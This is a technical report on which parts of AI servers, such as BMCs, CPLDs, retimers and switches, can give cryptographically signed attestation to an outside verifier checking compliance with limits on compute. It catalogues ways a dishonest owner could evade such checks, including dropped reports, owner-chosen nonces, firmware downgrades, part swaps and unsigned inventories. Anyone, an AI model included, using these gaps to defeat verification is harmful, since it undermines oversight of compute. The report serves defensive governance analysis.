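# AI server parts that give no cryptographic evidence: management controllers, switches, retimers and programmable logic

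## The parts of an AI server and how a part proves its identity

An AI server is a computer built around several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out the huge numbers of parallel multiplications that AI models need. The server also contains dozens of other chips, which move data, switch on power in the right order, monitor temperatures and connect the server to a network. Many of these run firmware, the low-level software stored in a device. Some, but not all, can also produce an attestation, which is a signed report of what the chip is and what firmware it runs. The report incorporates a random number supplied by the checker, to show that it is new.

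A company that trusts its own machines can mostly tolerate the gaps. They matter far more in a governed system, where an outside party, the verifier, checks that the owner complies with limits on its chips. The verifier may want to know how many GPUs the machine holds and how they connect, but it gets this information through the owner's hardware.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

A common design puts eight GPUs in one box. NVIDIA's (2025) user guide for its DGX H100 and H200 servers lists eight GPUs, two 56-core Intel CPUs, 2 TB of memory, ten drives, ten high-speed network adapters and six power supplies. The chassis is 356 mm high and weighs up to 130 kg.

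The CPUs run the operating system and hand work to the GPUs. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and NVSwitch chips join many of these links so that any GPU can reach any other, at 900 GB/s in this generation. Most other traffic uses PCIe, the standard link between a computer and its devices. A PCIe switch lets several devices share a connection to the CPU. A retimer sits partway along a link, receives the degraded signal, and sends on a clean copy. Network adapters carry data to and from other servers. The larger ones, which NVIDIA calls data processing units (DPUs), are small computers with their own processor cores.

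A separate set of chips manages the machine. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that powers, monitors and updates the server. Administrators can log in to it to control the server remotely through a virtual keyboard and screen. The DGX will not boot with fewer than three working power supplies, but its BMC stays available. NVIDIA's GPU baseboard has its own management controller, the HMC, which is subordinate to the host's BMC. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, requires a controller of this kind on every multi-GPU baseboard. They wrote the specification for the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs.

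CPLDs and FPGAs are chips whose logic is loaded after manufacture. On server boards they turn on the power rails in sequence, hold other chips in reset until conditions are right, and route control signals, so some cheap parts have considerable influence over expensive ones. Power supplies, which convert mains current into the direct current that the boards use, also have firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* has separate entries for the BMC, two CPLDs, the HMC, the FPGA, the NVSwitches, PCIe switches from Broadcom, retimers from Astera Labs, and power supplies from two makers. Each power supply from one of those makers has three separately numbered pieces of firmware. Evidence about the whole machine would therefore require several companies to cooperate.

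### The NVLink rack

The other common design spreads the machine over a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200 lists 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, and nine switch trays, each with two NVSwitch chips, for a total of 72 GPUs. Each switch chip has 72 NVLink ports, so the rack has 1,296 ports, or 18 per GPU. Copper cables in a cartridge at the back connect the trays. Power shelves feed a shared bus bar at about 50 volts, and the rack draws roughly 120 kW. A rack drawing from Hot Chips (2025), a chip-industry conference, shows the switch trays in the middle of the stack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other.

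In the DGX H100, the NVSwitches share a tray with the GPUs. In the rack, they have separate trays with their own CPU, operating system and BMC, and these trays run the software that controls the NVLink network. Whether two GPUs can reach each other therefore depends on trays that contain no GPUs. Each compute tray has three BMCs, one of its own and one on each of its two DPUs, and each switch tray has one, so the rack has 63 BMCs, not counting the HMCs.

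NVIDIA's newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same basic layout as the GB200 rack. NVIDIA says it is in full production and lists the same 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and nine NVLink switch units, but 144 ConnectX network adapters instead of 72. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* also describes a Rubin version of the eight-GPU server, the DGX Rubin NVL8.

### One attestation exchange

Attestation starts from a root of trust, the protected hardware that holds a device's signing key and takes the first measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic digest (a short fingerprint) of firmware or settings. The root of trust can sit inside the part it protects (an internal root of trust, or iRoT) or in a separate chip beside it (an external one, or eRoT). NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* documents an exchange for the GB200 switch tray, where each NVSwitch has an eRoT. A remote verifier checks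 one of those switches in five steps.

1. The verifier picks a random number and sends it to the tray's BMC, which passes it to the eRoT. On one of NVIDIA's two documented routes the number is 256 bits long. An attacker cannot guess it in advance, so a recording of an old report will not contain it.
2. The eRoT supplies its measurements: digests of the firmware in the switch's two flash memories and of the eRoT's own firmware. NVIDIA uses the SHA-384 hash function, and changing a single bit of firmware gives an entirely different digest.
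3. The eRoT signs the measurements together with the random number, using a private key that only the eRoT can access.
4. The verifier fetches the certificate chain, a series of signed statements that ties this key to the maker. In the scheme of the Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), the device's identity key signs a certificate for its attestation key, and the manufacturer's certificate authority signs one for the identity key. The verifier follows the signatures up to a root key that it already trusts.
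5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, a list of digests of known good firmware. For its networking products NVIDIA supplies these lists itself. On a match, the verifier knows that a genuine part reported approved firmware just now. On a mismatch, it can isolate the part, repair it or shut it off.

Many parts load their firmware in stages. Each stage then measures the next before running it, and the device can fold all the results into one register by the rule

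new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every stage and on their order, and later code cannot set the register back to a value of its choosing.

The owner controls the BMC, which carries the messages in both directions. The BMC cannot alter a signed report without invalidating the signature, but it can drop the report. The other documented route to the same evidence goes through the switch tray's operating system, where the random number is optional. If the caller leaves it out, the BMC generates one. A verifier that accepts a report made this way has no proof that the report is fresh, because the owner's controller chose the number.

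### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is the industry protocol for this exchange. It is published by DMTF, the standards body that also maintains the main server-management interfaces. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines the messages a device uses to present certificates and measurements, and it works over many kinds of connection. Inside a server, the messages usually travel over MCTP, which carries management traffic between chips. Version 1.4.0, of May 2025, includes signature methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. DMTF (2026) announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1. Hardware lags behind these versions. The GB200 switch tray, for example, uses version 1.1.

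A part can support SPDM without implementing all of its functions. SPDM leaves the challenge step optional, but the Open Compute Project makes it compulsory. The Project also requires devices to provide measurements, but only recommends that they sign them. The accelerator profile by Blocker and colleagues requires the ability to sign. A buyer or verifier therefore has to ask which SPDM functions a part implements.

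DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a method for making a device's keys from a secret and its firmware. Each chip holds a random value, the unique device secret, that nothing outside the key-generation hardware can read. At start-up the chip computes, in outline,

identifier = F(device secret, H(first changeable firmware))

where F is a one-way function, and it generates its keys from the result. Altered firmware gives a different identifier and so a different key, for which the maker has signed no certificate. The check does not depend on the suspect firmware reporting itself honestly.

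Caliptra, announced by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own chips. It uses DICE for its keys. Because the hardware description and firmware are public, outsiders can examine them rather than trust the maker's word, and a CPU from one company and a network adapter from another can contain the same root of trust.

### When the owner is the adversary

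Ordinary server security is designed for an honest owner who needs protection from dishonest outsiders or suppliers. For example, the Open Compute Project specification opens with the question of whether a network adapter still contains the firmware that its manufacturer installed. The cloud company that bought the adapter is the one asking. Similarly, the BMC in NVIDIA's DGX H100 ships with "admin" as both username and password, and NVIDIA tells customers to change the password and keep the BMC on an isolated, firewalled network. This is good advice against an intruder, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to misreport the machine, because the owner has the new password.

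A verifier of a governed system faces a different adversary, one that owns the machine, holds every administrator password, and can open the case and work on the boards for as long as it likes. Customers normally own their machines. In NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, for example, the customer owns and manages the hardware, whether in its own data centre or a rented one. Lenovo's *The H100/H200 GPU Model components* lists the HMC card and the PCIe switch board among the parts that a trained technician can replace in the field. The adversary initially lacks the private keys inside the roots of trust and the makers' signing keys. How much it would cost to obtain or bypass them is an empirical question.

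Several otherwise reasonable features of the OCP specification are a problem when the owner is the suspect. The device owner sets the key that authorises updates to a device's critical configuration. The owner may also add its own certificate chain to a device or replace the manufacturer's chain with it, so an outside verifier should insist on the manufacturer's. The specification leaves it to local policy whether to admit a device that cannot attest at all, and the server's own CPU or BMC may apply that policy.

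Physical access creates further problems. According to the specification, firmware on an external flash chip can change after the check and before the device runs it, and someone can also replace the chip. The specification therefore requires a check on every read. It also forbids any "purely software mechanism" for resetting a device's measurements separately from the system they describe, but that ban does not cover a person who opens the case and uses the reset wire.

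### Four grades of evidence

How much a verifier can learn about a part depends on which of four grades of evidence the part offers.

| Grade | What reaches the verifier | What a dishonest owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Nothing | Replace or reprogram the part unseen |
| Unsigned inventory | A name, serial number or version, as plain data | Edit the data at its source or on the way |
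| Secure boot, enforced but not reported | Nothing from the part; only the maker's general statement that it rejects unsigned firmware | Swap the part, or run an old signed version if the part allows it |
| Signed measurements | Digests and a random number, signed with a key that the maker certified | Withhold the report, or relay one from a genuine part elsewhere |

Unsigned inventory is the easiest to mistake for stronger evidence because it can be very detailed. Blocker and colleagues require each accelerator to carry a small memory chip with its manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number, but the required fields do not include a signature. The data may also pass through more than one controller. *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) uses Redfish, the standard web interface for managing servers, and describes add-on modules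 with their own BMCs. The system's BMC merges the modules' records into its own, so a verifier reading the merged list relies on both controllers.

Secure boot constrains a part's owner more than its place in the table suggests. The part runs only firmware signed by its maker, so the owner cannot simply write a dishonest version and install it. But a remote verifier cannot tell such a part from a substitute that accepts any firmware. Update routes can differ even within one tray. In the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA sends BMC, FPGA and NVSwitch updates through an eRoT, which validates them first, but the CPU updates the CPLD directly.

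Each grade applies to one part in one product as of a given date. As of 2026, NVIDIA's documentation describes signed measurements for many BMCs and NVLink switches, so the type of chip alone no longer determines the grade.

### Identity, firmware and composition

Even the best grade covers only some of what a verifier may want to know. The certificate chain establishes a part's identity, meaning which individual chip it is and who made it. Comparing the measurements with reference values establishes which firmware it runs. No single part's signature covers the system's composition, meaning which chips it contains, how many there are and how they are connected.

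In the Open Compute Project's attestation model, each device reports only on itself. A PCIe bridge may relay messages from a drive behind it, but it is not responsible for checking the drive. The platform, meaning the server or a service acting for it, collects the reports into an inventory. Comparing that inventory with a list of expected parts is optional.

In NVIDIA's example for the GB200 switch tray, the BMC answers a request for the attestable parts with an unsigned list of five names and a count of five. If all five parts' signed reports then pass verification, they show that five genuine parts with approved firmware answered. The tray could still contain a sixth part, or the five could be in different trays.

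## Vendor documents: which parts of NVIDIA servers sign evidence

Two kinds of NVIDIA document help establish which parts of its servers can attest. Firmware inventories list the parts that have their own firmware, with a separate row for each external root of trust (eRoT). Attestation guides describe which chip signs a report, what data it signs and how a verifier fetches the result. The inventories cover more systems but are weaker evidence, because an eRoT row indicates that a security chip is present, not that an outsider can obtain a signed report from it. The inventories are also unsigned.

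### The DGX H100 inventory

NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* includes a sample inventory from a DGX H100. The file names of the update packages date them to November and December 2023. Of the inventory's 66 rows, 17 are for eRoTs, 17 are for the parts they protect, and 12 are for small configuration memories in the GPUs and NVSwitches. The other 20 are for parts without an eRoT: ten retimers, two PCIe switches on the motherboard, two CPLDs and six power supplies.

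The PCIe switch on this machine's GPU baseboard has an eRoT and the two on the motherboard do not, so the kind of chip does not determine whether it has one. For a verifier who cares about composition, the most important gaps are the switches and retimers, which carry data, and the CPLDs, which control power and resets. The CPLDs can also be rewritten in the field, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, with packages dated June 2026, lists an update time of 18 minutes and 15 seconds for the one on the motherboard. This does not establish whether that CPLD would accept firmware from anyone other than NVIDIA.

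The 2026 guide still lists eRoTs for the host BMC, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the CPUs) and the GPU tray. It also gives versions for parts missing from the sample, including the drives and a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that keeps a record of what the CPU loads at start-up.

### The DGX B200 and B300

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next one, Blackwell. The B200 guide has its own edition of the inventory page, *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*, but its sample is not evidence about the B200, because NVIDIA apparently copied the Hopper output and changed the model name. All 66 rows have the same names and version numbers as the H100 sample. The GPU firmware versions begin with 96, as they do for the H100 in the 2026 guide, whereas those in NVIDIA's other samples for Blackwell GPUs begin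 with 97.

The B300 edition, NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*, has its own sample, with packages dated October 2025. Excluding the configuration memories, the two machines compare as follows.

| Part | DGX H100: parts | With eRoT | DGX B300: parts | With eRoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host BMC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Host BIOS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HMC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FPGA on the GPU baseboard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
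| GPUs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| NVSwitches | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| NVLink management adapter | none listed | – | 1 | 1 |
| PCIe switch on the GPU baseboard | 1 | 1 | none listed | – |
| Other PCIe switches | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Retimers | 10 | 0 | none listed | – |
| ConnectX network adapters | none listed | – | 10 | 0 |
| Parts that NVIDIA labels SMA | none listed | – | 12 | 0 |
| CPLDs | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Power supplies | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
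| Total | 37 | 17 | 55 | 7 |

Unlike the H100, the B300 has no retimers and no PCIe switch on its GPU baseboard. The baseboard now has eight ConnectX adapters, which may do some of the same work. The B300 has twice as many CPLDs and power supplies as the H100, and in both systems these parts have no eRoT. Anyone who counted only eRoTs would conclude that the B300's GPUs had stopped giving evidence, which is almost certainly wrong.

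### Roots of trust inside the chip

A chip with an internal root of trust needs no eRoT, so a chip without an eRoT row may still provide evidence. The H100 GPU can have both kinds of root. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* describes a chain of trust that starts with an eRoT "if present" and continues through three controllers on the GPU chip. NVIDIA provides software that collects attestation evidence from its GPUs, starting with Hopper, and from NVSwitches. An independent library, described in Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*, also collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

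Network adapters also have internal roots of trust. The first edition of NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (August 2023) named only the ConnectX-7 adapter and the BlueField-3 DPU. A March 2025 revision added the ConnectX-8. The March 2026 edition, titled *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, also names the ConnectX-9 and the NVLink6 switch chip. The next edition has a page on how SPDM messages travel inside the server, *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, which lists all of these parts and adds "eRoT" without restricting it to any product. The eRoTs in the H100 and B300 inventories can therefore probably sign measurements too, though this is not certain.

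The ConnectX-9 uses DICE for its keys. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the factory writes one certificate into protected memory and the chip generates others each time it starts. NVIDIA's certificate chain, which an outside verifier needs, is in slot 0, and customers may load their own chains into other slots. For the BlueField-3, NVIDIA documents an internal root for the processor cores and network functions and an external root for the BMC.

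NVIDIA publishes reference values for these network devices as CoRIMs, a file format that the internet standards body IETF is still drafting. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists files for the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 and the BlueField-3. The IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows that in April 2025 NVIDIA's online service also held reference values for H100 GPU firmware and drivers and for NVSwitch firmware.

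NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026) lists only TPM attestation for the company's InfiniBand switches, which are commonly used to connect separate servers. The corresponding page for NVLink switches, NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2025), lists SPDM as well.

### The GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA's most detailed account of whole-tray attestation covers the GB200 rack's switch tray. It lists five eRoTs that respond to SPDM requests, one for the BMC, one for the FPGA, one for the start-up firmware of the tray's CPU and one for each of the two NVSwitches. The signing key belongs to the eRoT, so the signature identifies the eRoT and not the switch chip beside it. If an owner replaced the switch chip but left the eRoT and its flash memory in place, the signed report might not change. An internal root of trust is better for a verifier worried about substitution because it ties the key to the chip itself.

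The tray's CPU also has a TPM, which keeps digests of the start-up software in registers and can sign a copy of them, called a quote. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists eight registers but provides reference values for only two, which cover the core start-up firmware and the secure-boot policy. The register for the boot loaders has no reference value, so a verifier could detect a change since the last check but could not tell from NVIDIA's files whether the original value was good. The boot loaders start NVOS, the tray's Linux-based operating system, which runs the software that controls which GPUs may communicate over NVLink.

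The BMC collects the five SPDM reports, including the one about its own firmware, and provides them through its Redfish interface. NVOS also provides these reports and is the only source of the TPM quote, so a verifier with access to NVOS alone can fetch everything the tray can sign. The BMC and NVOS each require a login, and they have separate network ports.

None of the five attestable components is a CPLD. NVIDIA's firmware inventory for the switch BMC includes an entry called CPLD_0, the only entry without a meaningful version number. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* includes a sample from the update tool that shows four CPLDs in a GB200 switch tray, each with a version. The two inventories cover the same family of trays but list different numbers of CPLDs. The discrepancy is probably harmless, since the BMC may group all four under one name, but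 a remote verifier has no signed data to check this. The drive and the transceivers in the tool's list also have no eRoT.

### Compute trays and the Vera Rubin rack

The evidence for the trays that hold the GPUs is more indirect. The GB200 sample in NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process*, with packages from February 2025, has six eRoTs, one each for the BMC, the HMC, two CPUs and two FPGAs. The four GPUs and six network adapters have none, but their internal roots of trust probably make up for that. Five CPLDs also have no eRoT, and NVIDIA documents no internal root of trust for them.

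The GB300 is a later version of the same rack. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2026) lists separate CoRIMs for the compute tray's BMC package, HMC package and ConnectX-8 adapters. NVIDIA would have little reason to publish known good digests for parts that could not report any, so this is good indirect evidence that GB300 compute trays sign measurements. However, the HMC package contains firmware for six kinds of part, including a CPLD and the GPUs, and its CoRIM may not have a reference value for every part. On the switch tray, three of the four packages have a CoRIM, the exception being the CPLD package. The notes also give firmware versions for power shelves from two makers, but no CoRIM for them.

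The Vera Rubin samples in NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* date from January 2026 and contain even fewer eRoTs. The compute tray has two, for the BMC and the HMC, and no longer has any for the CPUs. Some of the CPU firmware entries are now labeled FMC, which in other root-of-trust designs stands for "first mutable code", the first changeable stage that the hardware measures. The CPUs may therefore now have an internal root of trust, though an inventory label is weak evidence for that. In the switch tray, the BMC and the CPU still have eRoTs but the switch chips do not. The switch chips are NVLink6, a generation on NVIDIA's list of chips that can attest for themselves.

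The two Vera Rubin trays list six CPLDs in total, none with an eRoT. No CPLD in the H100, B300 or GB200 samples has one either. GPUs and switch chips have changed from one kind of root of trust to the other, but the CPLDs have neither kind in any of these documents.

### Evidence part by part

The table summarizes these findings by grade of evidence. "Probable" means NVIDIA lists an eRoT for the part, or publishes a CoRIM for its firmware package, but describes no procedure for fetching a signed report from the part in that system. "Unsigned inventory" describes what NVIDIA's documents show. Some parts with that label may also enforce secure boot, as certain retimer makers say theirs do.

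| System | Part | Grade of evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | GPUs, NVSwitches | Signed measurements | April 2025 |
| DGX H100 | Host BMC, BIOS, HMC, FPGA, baseboard PCIe switch | Signed measurements probable | Late 2023 |
| DGX H100 | Retimers, motherboard PCIe switches, CPLDs, power supplies | Unsigned inventory | Late 2023 |
| DGX B200 | Parts other than the GPUs | Unknown (sample copied from the H100) | – |
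| DGX B300 | Host BMC, BIOS, HMC, FPGA, NVSwitches, NVLink management adapter | Signed measurements probable | October 2025 |
| DGX B300 | PCIe switches, CPLDs, SMA parts, power supplies | Unsigned inventory | October 2025 |
| Blackwell systems generally | GPUs | Signed measurements | Undated |
| GB200 switch tray | BMC, FPGA, CPU start-up firmware, NVSwitches | Signed measurements | March 2026 |
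| GB200 switch tray | Boot loaders of the operating system | Signed measurements, but no reference values | December 2025 |
| GB200 switch tray | CPLDs, drive, transceivers | Unsigned inventory | December 2024 |
| GB200 compute tray | BMC, HMC, CPUs, FPGAs | Signed measurements probable | February 2025 |
| GB200 compute tray | CPLDs | Unsigned inventory | February 2025 |
| GB300 compute tray | BMC, HMC | Signed measurements probable | April 2026 |
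| GB300 rack | Switch-tray CPLDs, power shelves | Versions in release notes, no reference values | April 2026 |
| Vera Rubin rack | NVLink6 switch chips | Signed measurements | March 2026 |
| Vera Rubin rack | BMCs, HMC, switch-tray CPU | Signed measurements probable | January 2026 |
| Vera Rubin rack | CPLDs, SMA parts, drives, transceivers | Unsigned inventory | January 2026 |
| Any system with the part | ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 | Signed measurements | August 2023 |
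| Any system with the part | ConnectX-8 | Signed measurements | March 2025 |
| Any system with the part | ConnectX-9 | Signed measurements | March 2026 |

### The contents of a signed report

NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists what each eRoT in the GB200 switch tray returns. Of the 64 numbered entries, 24 are unused, and NVIDIA supplies reference values for 28. Besides the firmware digests, these cover the eRoT's permanent configuration, the keys it accepts for firmware, and the fuses that block old versions. One entry records whether and how many times anyone has installed a debug token, which unlocks functions meant for engineers.

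The other 12 entries contain real data but have no reference value. Some are specific to one device, such as the eRoT's serial number, and others are background information, such as firmware build dates. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any entry without a reference value. That advice is reasonable for a company checking its own firmware, but in a governed system the serial number is one of the most useful things in the report. A verifier who recorded every serial number at installation could later detect that someone had replaced an eRoT.

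The Vera Rubin update tool allows downgrades of switch-tray firmware by default, and of BMC and compute-tray firmware if the administrator sets a flag. An old release still matches the reference file (CoRIM) that NVIDIA published for it. The signed report includes the firmware's security version, but a verifier catches the downgrade only if it sets a minimum version or stops accepting old reference files.

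Machines that nobody has tampered with can also fail the comparison. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* assumes that the GB200 switch tray's two firmware copies are identical, but after an update the tray takes a few minutes to make the second copy match the first. NVIDIA can also repair a Hopper GPU by programming fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers before version r550.127.05 wrongly report an attestation failure for a GPU repaired this way. A verifier needs a way to investigate such mismatches, because otherwise an owner could blame a repair for a mismatch caused by tampering.

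The newer chips sign similar material. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists digests of the switch chip's firmware, its hardware configuration, and the settings chosen by NVIDIA and by the server maker. It also lists debug-token status and device identifiers. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* has nearly the same entries, except that NVIDIA publishes no reference value for the hardware configuration. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* uses the same format. The report includes only digests of the settings, so a verifier can tell that they differ from the reference but not which setting changed.

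The names of the entries can mislead. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer reports loading a modified kernel module (the part of the GPU driver that runs in the host's operating system) and still passing attestation, including the comparison of the "driver" measurements. A pass therefore does not show that the host is running NVIDIA's unmodified driver.

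The tables for the eRoT, the NVLink6 chip and the ConnectX-9 contain no entry for the cable in a port, the device at the far end of a link or the number of GPUs in the system. A switch's evidence can show that it runs approved firmware without showing which GPUs it connects. Hopper GPUs and NVSwitches report in a different format, so these tables don't establish whether their reports include link information. In the GB300 rack, administrators can also partition the GPUs in software, so knowing all the cabling would not be enough to tell which GPUs can work together.

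The rack's records of its GPUs are unsigned and have been wrong by accident. The GB300 release notes describe a bug that appeared after a compute tray was replaced. The partition still showed at most 72 GPUs, and the command-line tool listed the replaced GPUs at location 0.0.0.0. NVIDIA's workaround is to query a different interface, which omits GPUs that are no longer present.

### What the operator exposes

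The hardware may be able to sign far more evidence than an outsider receives. On the GB200 switch tray, both routes to the evidence require a login that the owner controls. NVIDIA's general-purpose attestation software defines only two device types, GPU and NVSwitch. A cloud customer who runs it on a rented machine can check the GPUs, and the NVSwitches where the operator makes them accessible, but gets no evidence from the BMC, the FPGA or the network adapters, even where those parts could sign a report.

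NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording a secure deployment, reflects the same division. It has fields for the server model, the BMC firmware, and the number and topology of the GPUs. It tells the user to take the server model and BMC version from the hardware bill of materials, and the GPU firmware version from the output of a command on the host. These sources are sensible for a buyer who trusts the server maker and its own staff, but in a governed system the owner could have edited either of them.

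The verifier could obtain signed reports without an administrator's password by sending the owner a fresh random number for each part and having the owner return the reports. The signatures would reveal any alteration on the way. The verifier would need its own list of parts to check, based on the maker's records or a physical inspection, because a list from the owner's BMC could omit some. That list would include the CPLDs, although they provide no signed reports.

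## Vendor documents: other server builders and component makers

Many of the parts in NVIDIA's servers that give no signed evidence, such as the Astera Labs retimers in the DGX H100, come from other companies, whose documents might fill some of the gaps. But a specification can require a feature that few chips have, and a feature that a chip supports can be switched off in a given server.

### The Open Compute Project's requirements

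The Open Compute Project's attestation specification of June 2023 divides the work between the platform and the device. The platform must detect which devices are present, collect and verify a report from each, and then accept the device or take another action. The device must contain an unalterable root of trust, receive its identity and keys in a secure facility, run only firmware whose signature it has checked, and answer requests for signed measurements.

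For the last of the device's duties, the detailed requirements only recommend signing the measurements. A device could therefore meet them by proving its identity and sending its firmware digests unsigned.

The specification also requires SPDM version 1.2 or later. NVIDIA documents version 1.1 for its NVLink6 switch chip and its network adapters, so even some of the best-documented parts fall short. Microchip's *Protecting the Storage Platform Through Measurement and Attestation* (2020) says it takes close to three years to get from a design decision to a finished chip, so chips designed to meet a mid-2023 requirement might not appear until 2026.

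### Parts behind an attesting device

Under the Open Compute Project's model, a device's attestation does not cover other devices attached to it. The specification suggests natural boundaries for a device, such as an add-in card, a drive, or a root of trust together with the chip it protects, but lets the maker decide what the device includes. The measurements must cover everything that affects the device's security. That could include the firmware of a retimer on the same card, but a verifier can only tell whether it does from the maker's list of measurements.

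Suppose a GPU baseboard holds eight GPUs, a management controller and several retimers, and the GPUs and controller all return valid signed reports. The verifier then has good evidence about those nine parts, but none about the retimers unless they return signed reports of their own or one of the nine reports includes a digest of their firmware. The controller may well have the retimers' firmware versions, but if it lists them outside its signed report, they are inventory data, not cryptographic evidence.

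The draft management specification by Blocker and colleagues describes this kind of baseboard, including its PCIe switches and retimers. The host's BMC manages attestation through the baseboard controller's Redfish interface. The specification's requirement to sign measurements comes from a profile for accelerators, so a buyer can't assume it covers all the other chips on the board.

The platform also has to know which parts to request evidence from. The Open Compute Project wants an inventory of all security-relevant devices, including those that cannot attest, but treats the method of finding them as out of scope. It allows a platform to hold the PCIe links in reset until the devices have passed their checks. This helps protect against a bad network card, but much less against the owner, who controls the platform and whose boards may use a CPLD without a root of trust to operate the reset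 lines.

One way around the rule is to have a trusted chip check its neighbours and include the results in its own signed report. OpenPRoT's *SPDM*, a specification for platform root-of-trust firmware, allows a device to send requests to the parts below it and answer requests from above. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's checks as well as its identity, and the chip could still only check parts that can respond.

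### Retimers and PCIe switches

In *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*, Chhodavdia gives Astera Labs' view of how connectivity chips should start up. Chhodavdia argues that retimers need secure boot even though they look transparent to traffic, because an attacker could use their firmware and management interfaces, and one system may contain many retimers. Chhodavdia recommends measurements and attestation as well as secure boot for switches, because they usually have more firmware and more influence, including over routing.

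This is a sensible division for a company protecting its own data centre. For an outside verifier, it would leave retimers in the grade of parts that may reject unsigned firmware but cannot prove that they do. The article is general guidance and names no product, so it doesn't establish that the Astera retimers in a DGX H100 enforce secure boot, or that any Astera switch can attest.

Chhodavdia also describes several arrangements for the keys that sign firmware, and the choice matters when the customer, as owner, is the suspect. If the customer holds the only signing key, secure boot does not constrain the customer. In a hybrid arrangement, the vendor signs the first stage and the customer signs the later firmware, so the customer still controls most of what the chip does. If both must sign every stage, the customer cannot change the firmware alone.

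Even a vendor-held key may not be enough. According to Chhodavdia, many implementations check the signature on the main firmware but not on related files, such as configuration data and recovery images. An attacker may then be able to change how the chip behaves without altering the signed firmware. A verifier should ask which files the signature covers, as well as who holds the key.

In 2020, Microchip wrote that measurements need a signature specific to the device. It also said that it planned to build security into its next generation of storage products, but this statement did not cover its PCIe switches.

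Broadcom and Microchip employees contributed to the Open Compute Project's specification, and Marvell helps develop Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design. This makes it more likely that the three companies build such features into their chips, but is not evidence about any particular PCIe switch.

### Programmable logic

None of the CPLDs in NVIDIA's sample inventories has an eRoT, but programmable chips can take part in attestation and even be the root of trust. AMI (2023), a firmware company, announced a demonstration of CPU attestation on an AMD platform. AMI's product uses the Mach-NX, a programmable chip from Lattice, as the server's root of trust.

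A server designer chooses a chip like this for its security features. The CPLD that switches on the power rails may be a simpler part with no signing key. AMI's announcement provides no evidence about the CPLDs in AI servers.

AMD makes larger programmable chips and sells some of them on add-in cards under the Alveo name. The introduction to AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* names two protocols that a server's BMC can use to manage the cards, neither of which is an attestation protocol. One is AMD's own, and the other is PLDM, a standard protocol for monitoring devices and updating their firmware.

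One Alveo card, the MA35D, does support SPDM, although it uses fixed-function chips instead of an FPGA. According to AMD's *SPDM Attestation* (2023), the card reports digests of ten firmware images, which can be compared with a reference file, but "Signature and Challenge are not supported". The BMC that relays the digests could therefore replace a bad one with the expected value, and the verifier could not detect the change. For a governed system, this card's SPDM reports are no better evidence than an unsigned inventory.

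### AMD's accelerator servers

The August 2025 release notes for AMD's Instinct MI325X, an accelerator that competes with NVIDIA's GPUs, list firmware versions for a root of trust, a management controller, two FPGAs, retimers and voltage regulators (AMD, 2025). The notes don't mention attestation. Two searches for an AMD document on signed evidence from the MI300 series, which includes the MI325X, found nothing. The root of trust entry suggests that the hardware might be able to sign something, but it doesn't establish what, or whether an outsider could obtain the signed output.

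ServeTheHome, a website that reviews server hardware, took apart several MI325X systems and found that the baseboard's management controller is on a removable card held in by a few screws. The card's main chip appears to be an ASPEED AST2600, a BMC chip. An owner could therefore reach the controller easily, though the root of trust might reject altered firmware.

AMD makes much stronger claims for Helios, its newer rack with 72 MI455X GPUs. AMD (2026) lists DICE identity and attestation for individual devices, and encryption on the links. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* promises "continuous attestation at every layer". Neither document names the parts that sign, so it is unclear whether "every layer" includes the power shelves, the retimers and the CPLDs.

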